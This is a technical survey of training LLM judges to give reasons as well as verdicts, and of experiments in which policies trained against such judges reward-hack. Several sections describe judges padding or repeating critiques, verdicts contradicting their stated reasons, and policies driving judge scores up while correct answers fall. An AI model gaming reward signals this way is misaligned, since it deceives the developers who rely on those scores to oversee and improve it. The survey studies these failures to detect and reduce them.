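A cue test only requires sending prompts, so anyone can run it on a commercial model. If an irrelevant label changes the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale leaves out something that affected the outcome. If the verdict doesn't change, the test rules out only that cue's influence on that kind of text. The most useful cues to test are those that will appear in the judge's real inputs, such as padding, a confident tone or a model's name.

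Replacing the rationale requires control over the text that comes before the verdict, which is easy with open weights but not always possible through a commercial service. If the verdict stays the same when the reasons are missing or reversed, people should not use those reasons to explain it, and a developer who needs only verdicts could try omitting the reasons to save computation. If the verdict changes, the text has some influence, and the next step is to remove reasons one at a time from rationales that people intend to rely on.

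Probes are better suited to finding doubtful verdicts than to checking explanations. On LLMBar, the probes' confidence was a much better guide to which verdicts to trust than the judges' own confidence, which was misleading. However, a probe trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2, so a probe needs human labels from the same kind of data it will be used on. Editing activations can show that particular parts of the network carry a bias, such as position bias, which gives a developer something to fix. For a judge that reasons before its verdict, neither method provides evidence about the written reasons unless someone applies it while the judge is writing them.

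## Training on the reasons as well as the verdict

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained judges with a grade for the rationale as well as the verdict. Their methods differ mainly in where the rationale grade comes from. It can be based on reasons that people wrote, an explanation from a stronger model, a model trained to predict grades based on human reasons, or checks that use no reference explanation. All of these grades reward a judge for writing better reasons, whether or not it uses them to decide, so none of them measures faithfulness.

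### Matching human reasons

The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, RationaleRM, turns the MetaJudge audit into a training reward. As in the audit, a model matches the judge's ranked reasons to the points in HelpSteer3's human comments. For speed, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters does the matching. The grade for the reasons is their average precision:

AP = (1/n) · Σₖ P@k · I(k)

Here n is the number of human points, and I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if it doesn't. P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. The full reward is

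R = AP × O

where O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judge therefore earns nothing for good reasons with a wrong verdict, and nothing for a right verdict if none of its reasons match.

Suppose a judge picks the right response and gives three ranked reasons, and the first and third match two of the four human points. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. Outcome-only training would give this judgment a reward of 1. If the second and third reasons matched instead, the average precision would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.29, so the judge scores higher when it starts with the reasons that mattered to people.

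However, extra reasons at the end of the list never lower this reward. A fourth reason that matches nothing leaves it at 0.42, and one that matches raises it to 0.60. The researchers prevented padding in the audit by fixing the number of reasons, but they dropped that rule for training.

### A bonus, and a model that predicts it

RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, keeps the full reward for a right verdict and adds a bonus for good reasons:

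R = −1 if the output has the wrong format

R = 0 if the verdict is wrong

R = 1 + λB if the verdict is right

B is 1 if the main points of the judge's critique and the human critique overlap with an F1 above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 mini compares the critiques. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, that error is the only human point that counts. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

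In the example above, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4, so if every reason counts as a main point,

F1 = 2 · (2/3 · 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) ≈ 0.57

The judgment earns the bonus, so its reward is 1 + λ. Reordering the reasons would not change this, but padding the list with a fourth reason that matches nothing would lower the F1 to exactly 0.50. That is not above the threshold, so the judge would lose the whole bonus.

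The effect of the bonus depends on the other judgments in the GRPO group. Suppose three of eight judgments are right and earn the bonus, three are right but don't earn it, and two are wrong. The table gives the advantage of each kind of judgment for two values of λ.

| Judgment | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the bonus | +0.97 | +1.12 |
| Right, without the bonus | +0.11 | −0.16 |
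| Wrong | −1.61 | −1.44 |

With the smaller bonus, training slightly reinforces a right verdict with poor reasons, and with the larger one it slightly discourages such a verdict. If all eight verdicts are right, λ cancels out, so the judgments with the bonus get positive advantages and the others get negative ones, with sizes that are the same for any λ above zero. A model trained only on outcomes learns nothing from such a group, which may partly explain why grading rationales also improves verdicts.

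Most of the training pairs have no human critiques. For those, the researchers trained a MetaRM, a copy of the judge model with a last layer that outputs a number. It reads the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward R that a human critique would have produced. Training minimises the squared error (M − R)², where M is the prediction. On a pair without a human critique, a right verdict then earns

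1 + max(0, M − 1)

A prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3 to the reward, and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing. The MetaRM is itself a scalar reward model, so its score for a critique comes with no written explanation.

As the judge's writing changes during training, a MetaRM trained only on early critiques becomes less accurate. At every step, the researchers update the MetaRM on the judge's new critiques of pairs that have human critiques, then use it to score its critiques of the other pairs. In a smaller experiment, they varied the reward on pairs without human critiques. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for judges trained from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

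| Reward on pairs without human critiques | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict and a MetaRM trained once | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict and a MetaRM updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaRM only | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Updating the MetaRM faster, with a higher learning rate and two passes over the data, lowered the Qwen judge's score to 54.1 percent. The researchers also tried giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques and rewarding verdicts alone on the others. This did worse than rewarding verdicts alone on every pair, and the researchers attribute the drop to conflicting reward signals. A developer who has critiques for only part of a dataset may therefore get a worse judge by using them on those pairs than by ignoring them.

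When the researchers used human critiques for only half of HelpSteer3, a judge trained with the updated MetaRM did about as well as one trained with all the critiques. This is good evidence that the MetaRM can replace half of the critiques within one dataset, but the researchers acknowledge that it is less certain to work as well on other kinds of data. Comparing critiques and running the MetaRM made each training step 26 percent longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17 percent longer for the 32-billion-parameter one, even with part of the work running in parallel.

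### References written by a stronger model

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, needs no human critiques. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for every training pair, as it did for their audit. During training, a meta-judge checks whether the judge's rationale identifies the decisive factors in the reference. The reward is

R = 1 if the verdict is right and the meta-judge approves the rationale, otherwise 0

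The judgment in the example would earn 1 if its matching reasons included the decisive ones, and 0 if they didn't. This reward is stricter than RM-NLHF's because it scores a right verdict with rejected reasons the same as a wrong verdict, while RM-NLHF still gives the right verdict 1. Unlike RationaleRM, it also gives no credit for a partial match.

Because a model writes the references, the method can use any preference dataset. But on pairs without human comments, the judge learns to rely on whatever Gemini's references present as decisive. If the label is wrong, training rewards the judge for reproducing Gemini's justification for it. Wrong labels also harm verdict-only training, but that training doesn't teach a particular argument for them.

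### Scoring the rationale without a reference

DeCert, published by Sun and colleagues in October 2026, treats a rationale as an argument for a verdict and checks whether the argument is sound, covers the important issues, and is sufficient to establish the verdict. Training still requires preference labels, but not reference explanations.

A program first divides the rationale into separate claims and records which claims depend on others. For each claim j, a model estimates how well the evidence supports it (gⱼ) and how well it follows from earlier claims (ℓⱼ), both from 0 to 1. The claim's own validity is gⱼℓⱼ. Its final score qⱼ is the lowest validity among the claim and everything it depends on, so a conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. With sₖ as the lowest qⱼ among the claims about criterion k, and ωₖ as the weight of that criterion,

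soundness = Πₖ sₖ^ωₖ

For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

For coverage, GPT-4o mini lists up to six issues that ought to decide the comparison. It sees the prompt and the responses but not the judge's rationale or verdict. Each issue t has an importance ρₜ from 1 to 3, and the program matches it to at most one claim in the rationale. Then

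coverage = Σₜ ρₜmₜqₜ / Σₜ ρₜ

where mₜ is 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none, and qₜ is the score of the matching claim. The program chooses the matching that makes coverage as high as possible.

The third score measures support for the verdict in the worst case. For each criterion, the verified conclusions limit response A's advantage to a range from Lₖ to Uₖ, where 1 means that A is better and −1 that B is better. If the rationale says nothing about a criterion, the range stays at −1 to 1. With v = 1 for a verdict in favour of A and −1 for B,

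margin = v · Σₖ ωₖ(Lₖ + Uₖ)/2 − Σₖ ωₖ(Uₖ − Lₖ)/2

support = (1 + margin)/2

Suppose a judge prefers A on a coding question. In its rationale, it establishes that A is better on correctness (0.40) and instructions (0.25) and that B is clearer (0.15), but it doesn't discuss completeness (0.20). The support is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, and the margin is 0.65 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.30. The 0.20 for completeness is subtracted because B might be more complete. The margin is still positive, so the verdict would stand even if B were more complete.

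Overall quality Q is the cube root of soundness × coverage × support, so a zero on any of them makes Q zero.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B divides instead of multiplying when converting metres per second to metres per hour, and arrives at about five minutes. Two judgments choose A, but one identifies the conversion error, while the other calls "about 5 minutes" factually correct and prefers A largely for its presentation.

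| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Support | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts the error | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Support is the same for both rationales because the conclusions in each favour A. A check that only compared each rationale with its own verdict would miss the difference between them.

The scores aren't used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues collect eight judgments for each training pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and rank them by

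(O + 0.5Q) / 1.5

A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a wrong verdict with good reasons still scores below any right one. When the eight judgments include both right and wrong verdicts, the best and worst form a pair for DPO. When all eight are right, DeCert can still form a pair, which a verdict-only method cannot. It pairs the judgments with the highest and lowest Q if the scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from cases where all eight were right. The judge first trains on the best judgments by supervised fine-tuning and then on the pairs.

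### Labels for every sentence

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) supervise a judge's intermediate decisions directly. The judge checks answers to questions from a search engine, one sentence at a time, with access to supporting documents. For each sentence, it decides whether the sentence agrees with the documents, reasons about what this implies, and then decides whether the sentence is true. (In this paper, "faithfulness" means agreement with the documents, which differs from its meaning in the previous section.) The two decisions can differ. If a document gives 1949 as the publication date of *1984*, an answer that Orwell wrote the novel in 1949 may look well supported, but he wrote it in 1948.

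Human annotators labelled both decisions for about 93,000 sentences and wrote a short reason for each judgment of truth. The judge learns from these by supervised fine-tuning and then by GRPO, with a reward for each sentence of

r = c + 0.5f

where c scores its decision about truth and f its decision about the documents. Only 13 percent of the sentences are incorrect, so the reward also includes extra credit for catching one and a penalty for missing one.

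The F1 for finding incorrect sentences was 0.319 for a judge trained only on labels for truth, 0.338 after fine-tuning on the full sequence of decisions, and 0.345 after reinforcement learning. These gains are small, and even the best judge misses or wrongly flags many sentences. When the reward was for truth alone, however, reinforcement learning made the judge worse than it was after fine-tuning. This kind of labelling suits factual answers, where an annotator can look up each sentence, but it's hard to see what the equivalent labels would be for a poem.

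### Gains over outcome-only training

For each of the four pairwise methods, the researchers compared training signals while keeping the starting model and the source of data the same. The table shows verdict accuracy.

| Method and starting model | Measure | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-14B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 80.3% | 84.6% |
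| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RM-NLHF, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 60.9% | 64.1% |
| DeCert, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 51.2% | 54.8% |

RationaleRM has the largest gains, mostly on JudgeBench, where the 14-billion-parameter judge improved from 70.0 to 79.1 percent. On RM-Bench, the larger judge gained 6.2 points on chat but nothing on maths or safety, where it already scored above 93 percent. Its biggest gain, from 76.2 to 95.2 percent on JudgeBench's coding questions, is eight more correct answers, since the category has only 42 pairs.

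The combined reward also improved the judge's reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a rationale consistency of 0.372 on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.211 after verdict-only training. One-sided praise, which verdict-only training had made common, almost disappeared. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, rationale consistency was 0.253, compared with 0.168 for the verdict-only judge and 0.239 for the untrained model. So on unfamiliar tasks, the combined reward mostly prevented the decline caused by verdict-only training and improved only slightly on the untrained model.

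R-Align improved the judges' reasons more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues reduced the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 46.9 to 29.2 percent, while its verdict accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. On PPE-Preference, spurious correctness fell from 45.7 to 26.9 percent and accuracy stayed at 65.7 percent. The pattern was the same but weaker for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, so some of this improvement may come from learning which points Gemini tends to stress, especially on PPE-Preference, which has no human comments.

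*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* overstates the gain from RM-NLHF. It reports an average of 64.8 percent for the full method, 3.2 points above the version without the bonus, but the seven scores listed beside that figure average 63.4, which makes the gain 1.9 points. The effect is probably real, because the judge improved on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and the smaller experiment with the MetaRM shows gains of about the same size. The correction matters more for two other findings. After the correction, giving the bonus even to wrong verdicts lowers the average by 0.6 points instead of 2.0. Training the MetaRM on data from outside HelpSteer3 as well lowers it by only 0.1, which is too little to show whether the extra data helps or hurts.

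The most direct test of DeCert adds the 3,000 pairs of right verdicts to outcome-only training of the Llama judge. Sun and colleagues found that the share of response pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7 to 52.9 percent on RM-Bench and from 39.1 to 42.6 percent on JudgeBench. The method also reduced position bias without training on swapped responses. But the extra pairs gave the judge more training data, and some of the judgments came from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's rationales usually scored higher, the judge may have learned partly to write like GPT-4o. A control that paired right verdicts at random, or used only judgments from Qwen3-8B, would separate these explanations.

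Sun and colleagues also changed an important fact in one response from each of 1,000 pairs and checked whether the rationale changed with it. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that fact in 64.5 percent of cases before training and 88.9 percent after. The share of cases in which it repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 34.0 to 11.1 percent. This shows that the rationales respond to what the responses contain, which a similarity score can't show, but it doesn't show that the verdict depends on the rationale.

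### Why the scores don't carry over between papers

The same judge can get very different benchmark scores in different papers, so these scores are not a reliable way to rank the methods. GRAM-R² scores 81.0 percent on JudgeBench in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and 43.7 percent in the paper by Sun and colleagues. The higher figure comes from the developers of GRAM-R². Sun and colleagues ran the public 8-billion-parameter version themselves and counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders.

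The stricter counting can't be the whole explanation. On RM-Bench, where Sun and colleagues report ordinary accuracy, GRAM-R² scores 69.8 percent in their paper and 85.7 in the other, so the prompt, the settings or the version of the model must also matter. RationaleRM's 82.0 percent on JudgeBench can't be compared directly with DeCert's 52.0, because the two figures don't measure the same thing.

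The one direct comparison between two of the methods comes from Sun and colleagues, who developed DeCert. On their own benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge averaged 60.7 percent. Their DeCert judge, trained from the same Qwen3-8B model on far fewer preference pairs, averaged 64.1, and their verdict-only judge averaged 60.9. This favours DeCert, but its developers ran the test, and the R-Align judge was used outside the set-up in which it was trained, so another group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

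### How judges exploit the reward

A judge can learn to exploit a reward for reasons just as it can exploit a reward for verdicts. In a RationaleRM experiment, a judge rewarded only for the average precision of its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them. The reward didn't depend on the verdict, so training had no way to keep the two consistent. Verdict-only training has the opposite problem, because it ignores the reasons.

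The results of the MetaRM experiment were less uniform. Removing the verdict check on pairs without human critiques slightly helped the Qwen judge but hurt the Llama judge, whose score on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0 to 35.6 percent. A developer couldn't have known in advance which model would need the check.

All four pairwise methods therefore put the verdict first. RationaleRM multiplies by it, R-Align and RM-NLHF give no credit for reasons behind a wrong verdict, and DeCert ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. As a result, a careful rationale on a mislabelled pair gets no credit, as in verdict-only training.

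*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes two other exploits. When the reward was based on recall, the judge earned more by padding its critiques, while its benchmark scores fell. Switching to F1 stopped this, but in longer runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Its critiques became very long, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts declined. The researchers then told the grading model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a zero.

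That repair works against an exploit someone has already noticed. RationaleRM's one-to-one matching gives no credit for a repeated reason, but its reward still favours long lists, much as recall does. A developer using it should track the number of reasons per judgment, and could hold that number constant during training, as the audit did.

### Valid reasons that earn nothing

When a reference leaves out a true reason, an audit underrates the judge. Training on that reference does more harm, because the judge learns to stop mentioning such reasons. Suppose annotators preferred a response for its tone, and a judge preferred it because the other response contained a wrong date. Under R-Align, the judge would get the same reward as if it had picked the wrong response. Under RM-NLHF, it would miss only the bonus, but in a group where every verdict is right, that is enough to give it a negative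 advantage.

Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail their check, which is some reassurance about the average case. RM-NLHF compares only main points, which should reduce disagreements over details. Neither helps when the judge finds a serious error that the annotators missed, and this will presumably happen more often as judges become better than annotators at checking facts and code.

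DeCert is meant to avoid the problem by checking whether a claim is true rather than whether someone else made it. Its soundness and support scores do this, but its coverage score depends on a list of issues that a language model writes in advance, and a rationale loses credit for omitting any of them. The list is still a kind of reference, although it contains no verdict and nobody has to annotate it. A judge that finds a decisive error missing from the list gets credit for a sound claim but none for coverage. If its rationale matches no listed issue, coverage and Q are both zero.

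The problem is much smaller where someone can check the reasons objectively. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, uses a "meta-verifier" that, according to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, penalises a judge for reporting defects that don't exist. If a judge claims that step 4 of a proof divides by zero, a grader can check step 4. It doesn't need to know whether a human reviewer made the same complaint, so an unexpected but correct objection can earn full credit. RationaleRM's developers present their method as an extension of this idea to subjective tasks. A claim such as "this letter sounds cold" can't be checked objectively, so the method relies on agreement with people instead.

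Many requests fall between these cases. A review of a travel plan might say that the museum is closed on Mondays and that the schedule feels rushed. A grader could check the first remark against the museum's opening hours and compare only the second with human opinions. None of the four methods separates reasons in this way, though DeCert's soundness score comes closest.

### Checking the grader

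Every method here relies on a grader to check the judge's reasons, so the grader needs its own validation. So far there is little evidence on how accurate these graders are. For RM-NLHF, GPT-5 mini got about one in seven of the hand-labelled critiques wrong, and the researchers name such errors as a source of weaker results and unstable training.

GRPO can magnify such mistakes. If all eight judgments in a group reach the right verdict and the grader denies the bonus to one of them, that judgment gets an advantage of −2.65, whatever the size of the bonus. If the grader is wrong, training pushes hardest against a good rationale. Developers could limit the damage by skipping groups in which only one judgment stands out, or by regrading that judgment.

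The evidence for R-Align's grader is indirect. Lai and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader because it agreed best with Gemini 3 Pro, with an F1 between 84 and 91 depending on the benchmark. They checked Gemini against people only on rationales that Qwen3-14B wrote before training. During training, a judge learns to write what the grader scores highly, so the grader is most likely to wrongly accept the later rationales. The MetaRM that wasn't updated declined, which shows that a grader that is accurate at the start of training can become inaccurate by the end.

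Sun and colleagues tested their scores by editing 2,000 judgments. The combined score fell in 89.5 percent of cases when they invented evidence, in 92.0 percent when they reversed the verdict, and in 67.4 percent when they removed key issues. It also fell after two harmless edits, in 16.5 percent of cases when they added a true advantage of the losing response and in 20.5 percent when they added true but irrelevant details. The first of these drops is a concern because a fair comparison should mention what the losing response does well.

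The weakest part is the list of issues. On 500 examples with human annotations, the issues GPT-4o mini found had an F1 of only 0.29 against the human ones, and the much more expensive GPT-4o reached 0.33. Some of the extra issues may be valid, for the reasons above, but coverage of this list makes up a third of the score, and the list overlaps little with the issues people found.

Tests of this kind may also fail to predict how well a grader works in training. Sun and colleagues compared their way of combining the three scores with a plain average. The plain average detected each type of harmful edit almost as often, within five percentage points, and made slightly fewer mistakes on the harmless edits. Yet the judge trained with it got 43.0 percent of RM-Bench right in both orders, worse than the 46.7 percent from training on verdicts alone, while the judge trained with their chosen method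 got 52.9 percent. Developers therefore have to train a judge with the grader and compare that judge's verdicts and reasons with new human labels that the grader did not help produce.

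## Using the judge to train another model

Benchmarks test a judge on responses collected in advance. During training, the policy generates the responses, and training keeps shifting them towards whatever the judge scores highly. To find out whether a judge remains reliable as the responses change, researchers train a policy with it and evaluate the policy by some other standard.

### How the experiments work

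Human ratings would be the best standard, but comparing a dozen judges takes ratings of thousands of responses from many stages of training. Researchers often use a stronger judge instead, in a design from a 2022 study of reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton:

1. A strong model, the reference judge, labels a collection of responses.
2. Smaller judges learn from those labels.
3. Policies train on the smaller judges' rewards.
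4. The reference judge scores the policies' responses to new prompts at regular intervals.

The smaller judges are imperfect copies of the reference judge, so the experiment treats the reference judge's score as the true one. If a policy's score from its training judge goes up while its score from the reference judge goes down, the policy is reward hacking by exploiting mistakes that only the training judge makes.

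The design can't detect a policy that exploits a mistake both judges make, because both scores rise just as they would if the policy had improved. A closer copy of the reference judge may share more of its mistakes, making this failure more likely. The results are therefore weak evidence about human preferences unless people have checked the reference judge on the kind of text the policies end up writing. Agreement with people on ordinary responses isn't enough, because training moves a policy away from them.

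### Judges that copied the reference judge's reasoning

In the study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues used the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The answer-only judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion, because they take more compute to train and run. The researchers first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained them with GRPO.

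The researchers used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. A run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 processors, half of which ran only the judge.

With answer-only judges, most policies eventually received a 9, the highest possible score, from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply, whatever the size of the training judge. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Neither adding a KL penalty nor giving the training judge rubrics written by the reference judge prevented the fall.

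Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored close to 9 with their own judge and also did very well with the reference judge, but only when the reasoning judge had copied the reference judge's reasoning. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed responses (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) alongside the results for the policies trained with it.

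| Judge | Agreement | Policies at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, copying first | 85.9 | High reference scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, copying first | 89.3 | High reference scores |

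A judge's agreement on fixed responses didn't predict how well it worked for training. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point but had opposite results. Even with copying, policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, still declined, though less than those trained with the answer-only judge of the same size.

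The judges gave these high scores to outputs that did not do what the user had asked. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this by reading the outputs, since the automatic scores all indicated success. One of the policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. That benchmark uses different prompts, compares responses in pairs and had GPT-4.1 as its judge. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8.

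Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective, as measured by the reference judge, and that supervising a judge's reasoning may be critical. The same results also support a less encouraging interpretation, that the judges learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so bad answers that scored well with them also scored well with the reference judge. Either way, the final policies were of little use for answering questions. Earlier versions may have been better. The reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, and the slow rise may have been real improvement.

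### Judges that only gave answers

Raychev and colleagues ran a similar experiment on short stories, and their results appear to contradict those from Meta and Yale. Their reference judge was the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which gives its verdict without reasoning. They used its labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning for the answer-only judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges.

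The researchers trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two new stories for every prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the winner and loser become a training pair. If the two verdicts cancel out, the program drops the pair. The reference judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points on this scale means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

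The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was when each policy was at its best.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
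| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight cover only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons. Each setting had a single training run per judge, so nobody knows how much the leads would change if the training were repeated.

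Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from about 1,810 to 1,970 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501.

More training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training another model. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that was right on 79.2 percent of fixed pairs produced a better policy than the later one that was right on 82.3 percent.

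Increasing the judge's size helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with answer-only judges, its five best snapshots had an average rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges. The policy's rating was slightly higher with the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,488) than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1,437).

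Larger policies peaked higher but could also decline sooner. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster.

All these ratings come from one reference judge, and a check with a different judge didn't confirm them. Raychev and colleagues had Qwen3-235B compare the best outputs from two of the settings, using 40 prompts from each. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5 percent, with an interval of 42 to 63 percent. The Elo leads in those settings, 135 and 269 points, would predict about 60 wins. Some shortfall is normal because the researchers used the reference judge's ratings to pick each policy's best point in training. But this shortfall is large, which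 suggests that much of the lead reflects the reference judge's particular preferences.

The judge's preferences also allowed a lot of repetition. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line. A person would notice this after reading ten of the stories, but a judge that compares two at a time can't detect it.

### Reconciling the two studies

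The studies used different training methods for their reasoning judges, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether a judge should reason. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, which also failed in the Meta and Yale study. Raychev's group could not have trained a judge to copy their reference judge's reasoning, because it wrote none.

In both studies, the judges that worked best had learned by direct imitation to reach a verdict the way the reference judge does. In the Meta and Yale study they learned to copy its reasoning, and in the story experiment they learned to answer without written reasoning. Both experiments may therefore have partly measured how closely a judge resembled the reference judge, including in its weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that when stories become unfamiliar, their judges may fall back on the preferences of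 the Qwen3 models they started from, and that the answer-only judges may share more of those preferences with the reference judge.

This would not explain why answer-only judges led to a collapse in one study and only a modest decline in the other. The story policies trained for about 460 steps with smaller batches, so their training may have ended before they could collapse. The studies also used different tasks and training algorithms. A better test would train both kinds of smaller judge from a reference judge that reasons and from one that doesn't, then have people rate the resulting policies.

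### A test with known answers

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a task on which a program can check whether the policy has improved. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school maths problems. The judges saw each problem and solution without the correct answer and said "Yes" or "No" with no reasoning. The table shows how a policy of 0.5 billion parameters changed over 150 steps, measured on 200 problems it hadn't trained on.

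| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Every judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training, but the policy solved no more problems with any of them. Within each family, the larger judge did less harm, which agrees with the finding that larger judges train models to write better stories. Across families, size alone didn't reliably predict the harm, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen one. Some of the accepted errors were simple. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which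 every step was right until the end, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang also ran the same training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be attributed to them. The weaker judges probably did cause its steep declines, though, because nothing similar happened with the correct reward.

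Accuracy on the training samples was a misleading measure of progress in these runs. It rose for 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, but in the four that Wang examined more closely, it rose mostly because the policy's random samples had moved towards the answer the policy already considered most likely. That answer was right no more often than before, so a developer who tracked only the training samples would have seen reward and accuracy both rise while the policy learned almost nothing.

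The experiment shows reward hacking without relying on another model's assessment, but it doesn't show that every judge fails this way. The judges it used were small and didn't reason, and a judge that redid the addition would have caught the error above.

### Why accuracy predicts so little

A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure several things that matter in training. The most obvious is whether its rewards distinguish between the responses the policy writes. If every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal from that group, even if the rewards are accurate.

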